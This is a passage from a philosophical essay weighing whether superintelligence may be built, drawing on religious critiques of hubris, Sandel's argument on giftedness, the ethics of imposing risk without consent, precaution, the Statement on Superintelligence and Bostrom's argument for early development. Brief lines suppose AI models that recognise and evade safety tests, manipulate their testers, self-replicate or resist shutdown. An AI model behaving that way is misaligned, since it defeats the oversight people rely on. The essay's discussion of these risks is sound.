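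Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", but he accepts that AI systems already surpass human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, and does not object to this. In his view, they remain machines that imitate some functions of intelligence without a body, a conscience or any understanding of what love is. A machine could therefore outperform people in every field without surpassing them in the sense he cares about. His argument clearly condemns building superintelligence as humanity's successor, but it is much less clear that it condemns building one to cure diseases.

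### Pride and idolatry in a Muslim editorial

The Canadian Muslim Journal's *Humility or Hubris* (2026) recalls that Iblis, the Satan of the Qur'an, fell because he compared himself with Adam and said, "I am better than him", not because he lacked intelligence. The editors think that people repeat his mistake when they measure human worth by computing speed. They believe human dignity comes from moral responsibility, consciousness and the spirit that God breathed into human beings. They describe angels as having great power and no pride, and would welcome AI that served people in that spirit, for example by helping doctors find diseases earlier.

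The editorial is one publication's opinion, not a ruling by religious scholars, but it addresses superintelligence more directly than Leo does. It starts from a lecture in Toronto at which Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton warned of human extinction, and it supports the call by Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for global limits on superintelligence. Leo dwells on what people gain by living with their limits, while the editorial compares the promise of defeating death to Satan's offer of a Tree of Immortality. It therefore treats the promise mainly as a deception that people should distrust whether or not frailty is good for them.

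Their most distinctive charge is idolatry. The Islamic doctrine of *tawḥīd*, the oneness of God, separates the creator absolutely from everything created, and the editors complain that enthusiasts describe superintelligence as all-knowing and all-powerful. Some enthusiasts do talk this way. In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick cites a founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers in Silicon Valley. The founder dismissed the encyclical as showing no understanding of AI, and said that AI "displaces God" and is at least something like the Second Coming.

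Kaebnick's answer does not require religious faith. He borrows a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*, about whether things are good because God chooses them or God chooses them because they are good. A believer may reply that God and goodness are inseparable, but nobody can say that about AI, because it is easy to imagine a very powerful AI choosing something terrible. People therefore need a standard of goodness that does not come from the AI, and regulation that holds the AI to it. This is a good reason not to defer to a superintelligence, but it leaves open whether anyone may build one.

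### Sandel on life as a gift

The philosopher Michael Sandel defends limits on grounds meant to appeal to non-believers as well. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) asks what could be wrong with using genetic engineering to make healthy people stronger, cleverer or taller. He supposes that the techniques are safe and available to everyone, which removes the usual objections about danger and unfairness. He also doesn't think enhancement robs a child of freedom, since no child chooses its own genes anyway. He is still troubled by *hyperagency*, the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. In his view, it expresses a "drive to mastery" that makes people forget how much of what they have is a gift.

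Sandel's main example is parenthood. Parents cannot choose what their children will be like, and loving them anyway teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden", or to what comes without our asking. Sandel thinks that parents who design a child lose some of this humility, even if the child has a happy life. He does not object to medicine, because healing a sick child allows its natural abilities to flourish instead of overriding them.

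The closing part of Sandel's essay, which Macmillan's *The Case against Perfection* reprints for students, gives secular reasons for preserving a sense of giftedness. Without it, he argues, people would become less humble. They would also become responsible for far more, since parents would have to answer for every trait they chose or failed to choose. And they would feel less solidarity. Successful people who know their talents came by luck have a reason to share with the unlucky, but people who thought they had made themselves might feel they owed nobody anything. Sandel also fears that we would have nothing to admire "outside our own will".

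Much of this concerns changes to people's bodies and does not apply to machines. Building a superintelligence does not by itself alter anyone's children or diminish an athlete's talent. The general claim about mastery applies more easily, because Sandel thinks openness to the unbidden matters in the wider world as well as in families. Leo comes close to the same view when he contrasts God's grace with "Promethean dreams" of self-sufficiency (in Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods), although he too is discussing human enhancement there.

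### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects to describing AI systems as "superhuman". At a conference in September 2023, she questioned Bengio, who had been warning audiences that humans might lose control to "superhuman" AI. She agreed that powerful, unreliable systems are dangerous in defence and critical infrastructure, and that governments urgently need to control them. But she asked how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver".

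She argues that calling a machine superhuman implies that it has more of whatever makes us human, when it actually has more speed or accuracy. People who accept the label may come to think of themselves as slow problem-solvers, and to value human agency and autonomy less. She thinks enthusiasts and alarmists both encourage this by describing the machine as a superior kind of being.

Vallor's 2024 description of AI as a tool that answers questions and makes pictures is out of date, since AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own. This doesn't undermine her argument, because a machine can act without feeling anything. Her argument has less force against Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns performance. A system might comfort the bereaved or negotiate a treaty better than any human and still feel nothing, and the people affected would still have to deal with its abilities.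 Vallor gives a good reason to describe such a system carefully. Psychologists could test whether the word "superhuman" lowers people's opinion of themselves.

Leo, the Muslim editors and Vallor all believe that human worth does not depend on being the most intelligent thing. If they are right, building something more intelligent would not reduce anyone's worth, so a critic cannot object to it on that ground alone. The critic can still argue that people would *treat* one another as worth less, or that they would lose the habit of deciding things for themselves.

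### Is the drive to mastery enough to make an act wrong?

Sandel's critics have focused on whether an attitude can make an act impermissible. Kamm (2006), in *What Is and Is Not Wrong with Enhancement?*, doubts that it can, and Kurtulmuş (2018), in *Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel’s The Case Against Perfection*, sets out her reasoning. Someone who wants mastery as a means to a good end, such as a child's health, values something outside his own will. Someone who wants mastery for its own sake may want other things too, and can still be grateful for good things he did nothing to bring about. Even a person who wants nothing except mastery can act permissibly. In Kamm's example, which works like Sidgwick's malicious prosecutor, a scientist looks for a cure for congenital blindness only because he wants to conquer nature, yet it would be absurd to tell him to stop.

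Sandel replied that he was concerned with enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" that would damage practices such as unconditional parental love, and was not judging individual motives. He added that altering ourselves to fit the world is a form of disempowerment, because free people would change the world to fit them. This last point hardly applies to superintelligence, which would change the world, unless people then felt they had to alter themselves to keep up.

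Kurtulmuş finds the point about social practices weak because damage to parental love or solidarity is a harm, which anyone who does not define harm too narrowly can weigh against the benefits. Danaher, a legal scholar, accepts that solidarity is valuable but warns against overestimating its value. Kurtulmuş also relies on the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argued in 2011 that luck would still affect people's lives even if they had perfect control over genes. Two people with identical talents could have very different lives because so much depends on their surroundings, and the more fortunate one would still have reason to feel lucky.

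Kahane (2011) makes a different criticism in *Mastery Without Mystery*. He points out that people who master something usually learn how hard the world is to control. Parents who went through fertility treatment to choose an embryo would find it unpleasant, uncertain and largely outside their control. Total mastery is impossible anyway, since nobody can change the past or make two and two equal five. Kahane also suspects that some opponents of enhancement want mastery themselves, because they are trying to control the future and keep it familiar.

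Buchanan and Kahane both rely partly on the weakness of genetic enhancement, but superintelligence might be powerful. Kahane allows that a spoiled child whose every wish is granted at once can lose touch with reality, and that modern technology might affect adults similarly. People served by an obedient superintelligence would resemble that child far more than anxious parents at a fertility clinic do, so Sandel's worry may be more serious here than it is for genetic enhancement. But the worry assumes that the machine obeys. If it did not, people would face too much of the unbidden. Even with an obedient machine, Kamm's objection still holds, because the risk of becoming spoiled has to be weighed against the good the machine could do.

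### Which limits are worth keeping?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts medicine, so defenders of limits need to distinguish the limits that doctors may remove from those that people should keep. They usually propose allowing treatment and being wary of enhancement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), that distinction is hard to maintain. If treatment means restoring normal function, vaccines don't qualify, because they give healthy people a resistance to disease that they did not have before. Powered wheelchairs also go beyond normal function, since they can travel further than a person could walk without tiring, but nobody thinks engineers should limit their range for that reason. Lewens (2009), in *Enhancement and human nature*, considers enhancement so broad a category that a general ethical case about it is implausible.

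Even if philosophers could draw the line between treatment and enhancement, it would not settle much about superintelligence. Whether something is an enhancement depends on how people use it, and the same ankle operation can repair an injury or give a healthy cyclist an advantage. A superintelligence could in principle be used for both treatment and enhancement, and its builders could always point to the cures. A rule against certain uses would therefore not by itself forbid building the machine, and people with diseases it might cure would have a strong reason to want it.

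A more promising limit concerns who makes decisions. Leo insists that human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", must always guide technology and determine its limits. In his discussion of war, he says that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. Such a limit allows anaesthesia, vaccines and wheelchairs, since none of them takes over anyone's judgement. It rules out a superintelligence that governs people, even if it governs them kindly and makes fewer mistakes than they would. This objection to overreach is not only about danger, and it might hold even if a majority voted to hand over control, because later generations would inherit an arrangement they could not undo.

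People already let surgeons operate and judges pass sentence, usually without being able to check their reasoning. But they can still ask for reasons, appeal and choose someone else next time. This limit would permit building a superintelligence as long as people kept the same powers over it. That may be very hard with a machine that is better than its overseers at everything they do.

### Arguments for people who do not share the faith

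Sandel says that his argument "reaches beyond religion", but Kahane thinks it makes little sense without God. A believer who accepts whatever comes can trust that it belongs to a good plan. If there is no plan, people who accept whatever comes are leaving it to mere chance, and doing so when they could make things better suggests that they don't care about the outcome. Non-believers therefore have a reason to prefer mastery, other things being equal. Kahane also argues that humility towards the universe is a virtue only if humans have an appointed place in it, and he doubts that anyone can defend such a place without theology.

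He is persuasive about humility towards nature as a whole. But a person can be humble towards other people, or about her own judgement, without believing that she has an assigned place in the universe. Parts of the religious case require only that kind of humility. Neither Leo's belief that fulfilment comes through God's grace nor the doctrine of *tawḥīd* will persuade an atheist. But she can accept, on ordinary political grounds, that a few companies should not choose the values of machines that everyone must live with, and she can want people to keep the final say over their own affairs. Leo's claim that weakness teaches compassion is somewhere in between, since many people will recognise it from experience and still want as little weakness as possible.

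Kurtulmuş says that one mistake of past eugenics was imposing a single vision of the good life. A ban on superintelligence based only on the spiritual value of human limits would be open to a similar complaint, as would a decision to build it based only on the transhumanist hope of escaping those limits. Leo asks companies to submit their moral frameworks to open discussion before building them into machines that others must live with. By the same standard, a church that wants its view of human limits made into law has to defend that view to people who do not share its faith.

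## The duty not to expose others to catastrophic risk without consent

People of any faith or none can agree that it is wrong to gamble with someone else's life without asking. Developers owe this restraint to the people they would put at risk, so a modest and well-meaning developer can break the duty as easily as a vain one. Those people have a complaint even if no harm results. Some philosophers think that a risk wrongs nobody if it causes no harm, but they would still say that people shouldn't drive drunk. Like a drunk driver, a developer has to choose before anyone knows how things will turn out.

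### The taxi driver and the opening bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The impatient driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Anyone sane would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

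The passengers know the probability of disaster, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also endanger eight billion lives instead of four. And the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks each of these differences strengthens Altman's obligation to hold back.

He is plainly right about asking for consent. The difference in stakes is harder to judge, because the possible benefits grow along with the possible harm. A passenger with forty years left to live would lose nearly five months on average by accepting a 1 per cent chance of death, an absurd trade for five minutes. If AI could add decades to people's lives, the trade would no longer be obviously absurd, and someone would have to calculate whether the benefit justified the risk.

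Häggström's precedent is the first test of a nuclear weapon, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". (The report is dated 1946, so the decision-makers may not have seen this wording before the test.) Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and also called for further research. Neither the nuclear test nor GPT-4 or GPT-5 ended the world, but the people in charge could not be sure of that beforehand.

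### A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

Restraint cannot mean taking no risk. If the taxi driver had proposed a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing his passengers, Häggström would not object. He thinks even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The acceptable level must therefore be above one in 10³⁰, and he asks whether one in a million would be acceptable.

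The usual way to answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the *expected* harm. For eight billion people the sum is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths.

Häggström calls the expected 8,000 deaths "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But 8,000 is an average, and the actual toll would be nowhere near it. If a drug gave each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying, about 8,000 of them would almost certainly die. With a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, there would almost certainly be no deaths, but there could be eight billion.

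Häggström distrusts such calculations when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. They resemble Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything a believer gives up on Earth. This kind of reasoning lets whoever names the largest stake win the argument. Bostrom, for example, conservatively put the number of people who might one day live on this planet at 10¹⁶, or ten million billion. Counting those lives raises the expected toll of a one-in-a-million extinction risk from 8,000 to 10 billion. Under some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include settling other galaxies, even a one in 10³⁰ risk has an expected toll of trillions of lives, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street. Häggström therefore takes the figure of 8,000 very seriously but does not treat it as proof that the risk is forbidden. He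 has also stopped relying on future generations when he argues about AI, because he thinks the danger to people alive now is reason enough.

This caution about arithmetic does little to help the developers' case, because some of them have acknowledged risks of 10 per cent or more, which are alarming without Pascal-style reasoning about tiny probabilities. At 10 per cent, the expected toll is 800 million deaths, and the probability is about the same as that of rolling a total of five with two dice.

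### The Faust parameter

In February 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, proposed a "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 2 per cent risk would mean 160 million expected deaths.

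Häggström describes the parameter more broadly, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would let AI development continue. He says that Aaronson justifies it partly by the hope that AI will save people from other dangers. Aaronson hopes that AI will help with crises such as climate change, but he gave 2 per cent as the risk he would accept for the sake of knowledge. The distinction matters because a person might reasonably accept much more risk to escape a disaster than to satisfy curiosity.

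The 2 per cent risk that Aaronson would accept in exchange for the answers is also easy to confuse with his forecast. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls having put the probability of a classic AI takeover at about 2 per cent too. He got that number, half in jest, by taking the geometric mean of the 50 per cent his most worried friends would think sane and the 0.1 per cent his other friends might. He gives a much higher probability to an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some part, so even by his own estimates the risk may exceed what he would accept.

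Häggström says only that his own Faust parameter is far above one in 10³⁰ and far below the present danger, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a number to one product at a time. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and the rest. The total chance of catastrophe then rises with each release, reaching 1 − 0.98ⁿ after *n* releases.

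| Releases, each with a 2 per cent risk | Chance of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% |

If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk of human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the 35th release. To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

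The calculation assumes that one safe release is no evidence about the next. But the danger might depend mostly on a single unknown, such as whether current alignment methods work at all. Each safe release would then be slight evidence that later ones will be safe, and the total risk would grow more slowly. Later models are more capable, however, so the risk per release might rise. In either case, somebody has to add up the risk across the whole industry, which no single company can do by examining its own product.

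A Faust parameter also reflects only what one person would accept, a limitation that better measurement would not fix. In the legend, Faust trades away his own soul. Aaronson is free to accept a 2 per cent risk for the sake of knowledge, but that does not entitle him to impose it on a neighbour who would rather live without knowing what preceded the Big Bang.

### Who has to show that the risk is small

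Because no one has measured the probability of disaster, much depends on what people should assume in the meantime. Häggström says developers should have to show that the risk is small before release. Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, the safety researcher who thinks doom is almost certain, make the same demand in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023).

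Ordinary Russian roulette, with a bullet in one of six chambers, carries a risk of about 17 per cent, which is within the range that Amodei has given for AI going badly. Hunt and Yampolskiy think superintelligence is worse, with a live round "in almost every chamber", because people cannot control what they cannot explain, predict or check. Their argument does not establish so high a risk. Nobody can predict the moves of a good chess program either, yet its owner can switch it off, and the two sides dispute whether people could still do that to a superintelligence. Other critics of the comparison include Bostrom, who prefers to speak of risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. But the comparison is too kind to developers in one respect, since someone who plays Russian roulette risks his own life, while developers would also be risking the lives of other people.

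*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) makes a better case for putting the onus on developers, also using a revolver. Hansson imagines opening the gun, checking it carefully and concluding that it is empty. He may then say that he *knows* it is unloaded, but if somebody points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can still reasonably refuse. The evidence is the same, but a mistake would now kill him. Hansson concludes that how much proof people should demand depends partly on what is at stake. He adds that when experts state a probability, everyone else must also allow for the chance that the experts are wrong, which may be the larger part of the risk.

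Companies try to meet the burden by testing their models before release. Häggström thinks such tests cannot meet it:

- No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and people went on finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.
- A capable enough model could recognise a test and conceal what it can do, so the tests work only on models that testers already have reason to trust.
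- Testers have to run a model in order to test it, which is itself dangerous if the model is very good at manipulating people.

These are sound reasons not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. They don't show how large the risk is, and a failed test can still reveal a danger in time. But if the burden of proof is on the developers, an unknown risk counts against them.

### Why nobody can ask everyone

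The taxi driver could ask three people for consent, but a developer would have to ask eight billion, and it is unclear what should happen if one of them said no. In medicine, *informed consent* means that a doctor explains the risks and the patient may refuse. Häggström draws on a 2006 article by Hansson about applying this idea to large projects. If every affected person had a veto, at least one would refuse almost any dam, airport or power station, and the technological progress that made societies rich would stop. If people do not have a veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent, because it leaves them "without the right to opt out".

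One solution would be to require unanimous consent only for projects that might kill everyone. Engineers could still build dams and airports, so the argument about lost progress would largely no longer apply. But a single healthy person could then permanently deny a superintelligence to every patient it might cure. Those patients would not have consented either, and a right of veto would not protect them from harm caused by someone else's refusal.

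Aaronson doubts that the demand for permission makes sense. He points out that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power or the car, all of which caused upheaval. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that changing society always requires permission from those affected. But it does not answer the objection about extinction, because no printer had reason to think that his press had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

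### What could make a risk acceptable without a veto

Philosophers have looked for a standard that is weaker than individual consent but still protects each person. Steigleder remarks in *Risk and Rights*, however, that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights have not gone beyond sketches.

Hansson himself proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that a fair system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to their advantage. Driving is an example. Drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive, and the same rules apply to all of them. Superintelligence does not currently meet this condition. A few companies create the danger, and nobody else can impose a comparable risk on them. Their owners stand to gain fortunes, whereas a farmer in Malawi can only hope that the benefits will reach her. Developers could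 make this fairer by guaranteeing her a share, but she would also have to gain enough to outweigh her own chance of dying, however much other people profited.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a *contractualist*, holds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. This deals with the veto problem, because only reasonable objections count. It also avoids the arithmetic that troubles Häggström, because contractualists compare individuals' complaints one by one rather than adding up small ones to outweigh a large one.

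Contractualists have their own difficulty with risk. Suppose a vaccine protects a million children from a deadly disease but will kill one of them through a rare reaction. The child who dies seems to have a stronger complaint than anyone else, so vaccination looks wrong if we judge it by what happens to him. But if we judge it by each child's prospects beforehand, every child is better off with the vaccine. Johann Frick defends judging by prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), and it is hard to see how a society could otherwise permit vaccines or ambulances.

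Judged by each person's prospects, a one-in-a-million risk of death from AI would be easy to justify. It is roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres, which people accept for a weekend away. If the risk were 10 per cent, a healthy thirty-year-old could reasonably reject a principle that lets companies proceed, especially if waiting would make the project safer. But someone with a terminal illness may object just as strongly to waiting. Contractualism therefore has to compare the objections of people who would die if the project went wrong with those of people who would die because of the delay. It also treats extinction as no worse for each person than a separate fatal accident with the same odds, so it leaves out whatever is bad about the end of humanity itself.

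Häggström argues for collective consent. He accepts that the medical model does not fit, but denies that this lets companies go ahead without asking. He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if all goes well, and he calls it an injustice to do this to people without clear democratic approval. He has in mind elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. A vote would still expose the losing side to a danger it had refused, so his answer depends on whether a majority has the authority to impose that danger on everyone else.

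### Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

Some of the people with the most to lose cannot vote or consent because they do not exist yet. The philosopher Hans Jonas made them central to *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He thought earlier moral philosophy had dealt with actions whose effects were close at hand, whereas modern technology could damage the conditions of life for people far in the future. His imperative was to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". Future people can do nothing for us in return, so the duty does not rest on a bargain. Jonas compared it to a parent's responsibility for a newborn.

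Jonas also argued that when so much is at stake and forecasts conflict, people should give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. One of his reasons was that long-range predictions about technology are unreliable. Another was that evolution proceeds by small steps and can make many errors without disaster, while technology takes a few enormous steps. He also argued that technical developments gather momentum, so people who plan to correct a mistake later may find that they no longer can. This last reason closely resembles the later worry about superintelligence, although Jonas was writing mainly about the environment, nuclear power and biology.

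Jonas's view of gambling explains why the rule is more than pessimism. Everyone sometimes puts other people's interests at risk, and he did not condemn that. But he held that nobody may stake the whole existence of humanity to make life better, because people can live without the highest good but not with the greatest evil. He thought someone may stake everything only to prevent the worst, as when a statesman leads his country into a desperate war because the alternative is its destruction.

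This principle forbids Aaronson's bargain at any serious probability of catastrophe, because answers to great questions are an improvement, as are abundance and longer lives. But if humanity were otherwise likely to destroy itself, and superintelligence offered the best chance of survival, Jonas's exception might apply. Much of the argument for building superintelligence is that humanity already faces such an emergency. Jonas also judged improvement and rescue from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, so his rule treats a cure for cancer as an improvement and gives no special standing to the people it would rescue.

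### Joy's call to give up some technologies

Similar fears led Bill Joy to propose the halt that Volkman called hubristic. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when Wired published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in April 2000. The essay concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and he counted machines more intelligent than people as part of robotics. Joy warned that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit. The technologies also would not require rare materials or large installations, as nuclear weapons do, so a small group could cause a catastrophe with little more than knowledge.

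Joy's answer was *relinquishment*. He argued that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The American decision to give up biological weapons under President Nixon encouraged him, as did the treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He knew that relinquishment would require intrusive inspection, and he wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

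Joy's precedent is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme in breach of it. A treaty on superintelligence would have one advantage that Joy did not foresee, because training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a laboratory. That advantage will shrink if the same results need less computing power in future. Joy's remedy is also very broad. Much of the knowledge behind superintelligence already helps doctors and programmers, and people can object to building superintelligence without opposing all AI research.

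### Does precaution forbid everything?

Jonas's rule is an ancestor of the *precautionary principle*, which now appears in many environmental laws and treaties. Hunt and Yampolskiy use a form of the principle that calls for positive proof of safety before anyone deploys a new technology. They add that when the stakes are so high, it is not enough to think we can probably control AI.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against anything not proven safe forbids every option, including the precaution itself. People who find the principle clear are usually considering only some of the dangers.

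Aaronson says he constantly thinks about the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, who felt certain that they were protecting the world. He argues that by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they left societies more dependent on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence acknowledge that it would do harm too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that it would forgo beneficial AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though fewer than it expects from the present course. Nobody could supply positive proof that such a treaty is safe, so Hunt and Yampolskiy's standard would block the ban as well as superintelligence if it were applied to both.

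Narrower versions of the principle avoid this result. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states only that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, which leaves plenty of room to argue about costs. Hansson similarly argues that decision-makers should not ignore early signs of danger just because scientists would want more evidence before putting them in a textbook. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, adds a requirement of consistency, under which a version of the principle must not condemn the same precaution it recommends.

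Stephen Gardiner gives the most exact version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapting conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should choose the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad, but only when

1. they have no reliable probabilities,
2. they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and
3. the other options have outcomes they could not accept.

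Superintelligence meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities, and extinction is an unacceptable outcome if anything is. The dispute is over how much the gains matter. Someone who has a good life and expects it to continue may care little about what a superintelligence could add, but someone who is dying cares a great deal, because caution guarantees her nothing worth having. Gardiner's principle also assumes that the worst outcome of caution is tolerable, which someone who expects nuclear war or an engineered plague would deny. Even so, the principle does not forbid everything, and it shows that the two sides would have to settle how much the gains matter and whether the worst outcome of caution is tolerable.

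Most writers apply precaution to unsafe AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) extends it to the decision to build generally intelligent machines at all. It argues that evolution has not shown that general intelligence is good for the species that has it, and that the capacity may be dangerous however well engineers align it. The paper is right that we should ask whether to build such machines before asking how to make them safe. But the history of a single species, humans, is weak evidence about a machine that people design for a purpose, and it adds little to the reasons for caution that come from AI itself.

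### The Statement on Superintelligence

The most prominent demand for restraint does not rely on these theories. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

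The two conditions correspond to the two halves of the duty. Scientific consensus concerns the size of the risk and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Public buy-in concerns consent, which the organisers also stressed at the launch. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* objected that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". Neither condition gives any individual a veto, so the Statement avoids Hansson's dilemma, but it asks for less than consent in the medical sense.

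More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day. The count reached 71,390 by late July 2026, including 5,000 who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The first names on the list are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also highlighted the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed too. Because the signatories are self-selected, the total is weak evidence of whether a majority of the public agrees, but their range shows that the demand is not confined to one political camp. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a longer text about keeping humans in charge of AI, has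 since drawn endorsements from Christian groups and trade unions, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Signatories and sympathisers read the sentence differently. One, writing in Asia Times, stressed that it is a call for a ban, unlike the institute's 2023 open letter, which was for a six-month pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thinks its purpose is to make many people's objections widely known, and that it need not imply any particular policy yet. He takes it to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything that has a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions. This principle is workable, but a regulator would still have to decide which training runs have such a chance.

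The conditions are also vague. The Statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which fields they should come from or how to measure buy-in. Stop the Race to Replace's *Say No To Reckless AI*, a later declaration, repeats both conditions but requires consensus that superintelligence *can* be built safely, where the 2025 text has *will*. Scientists might agree that a careful team could do it and still doubt that the company about to try is careful enough. In that case, the ban would stay in place under the 2025 wording but be lifted under the later one.

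Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), one of the harshest critiques of the ban, calls it futile because the 2023 letter also attracted more than 30,000 signatures and no laboratory paused. It also argues that a ban would be dangerous because research would move to China, rogue states or criminals. The 2023 letter's failure is good evidence that petitions alone do not stop companies, but it does not show that the companies were entitled to carry on. The warning about rivals is a more serious objection because, if it is correct, restraint by one developer might not make anyone safer.

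The Mindplex writer also believes that humanity has a cosmic duty to give birth to superintelligent "mind children", and recommends going full speed ahead, trusting that "the universe will provide". He is entitled to that faith, but not to risk the lives of people who do not share it. He argues, more practically, that only a good superintelligence can protect people from a bad one, which presupposes that somebody knows how to make a good one. If developers can show that they do, the Statement's scientific condition is within reach, and they would then only need to persuade the public. If they cannot, building faster may produce the bad superintelligence that people would need protection from.

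## The moral case for building superintelligence soon

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness and old age. If a superintelligence could find cures, some people would die because developers waited to build it. Bostrom (2026) makes the most careful argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He has warned about extinction from AI for decades and still takes the danger seriously, but he argues that people alive today might reasonably accept even a large risk of extinction.

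### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is deciding whether to have a risky operation. Without it, she has perhaps several months to live, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. She might die during the operation, but if she survives she gains many healthy years. She could also wait for a better surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because someone who declines to play goes home unharmed, while people who decline superintelligence will still die. He says "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" is as true as the warning that if anyone builds it, everyone dies.

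The argument rests on a *person-affecting view*, on which an outcome is good or bad only because of how it affects particular people, here those already alive. On this view, extinction is terrible because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, not because future generations would never be born. In earlier work, Bostrom took the opposite, impersonal view, on which even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes humanity's survival more likely.

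### Where the 97 per cent comes from

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without it people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone permanently had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 more years (1/0.0007).

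If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, a person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1 per cent.

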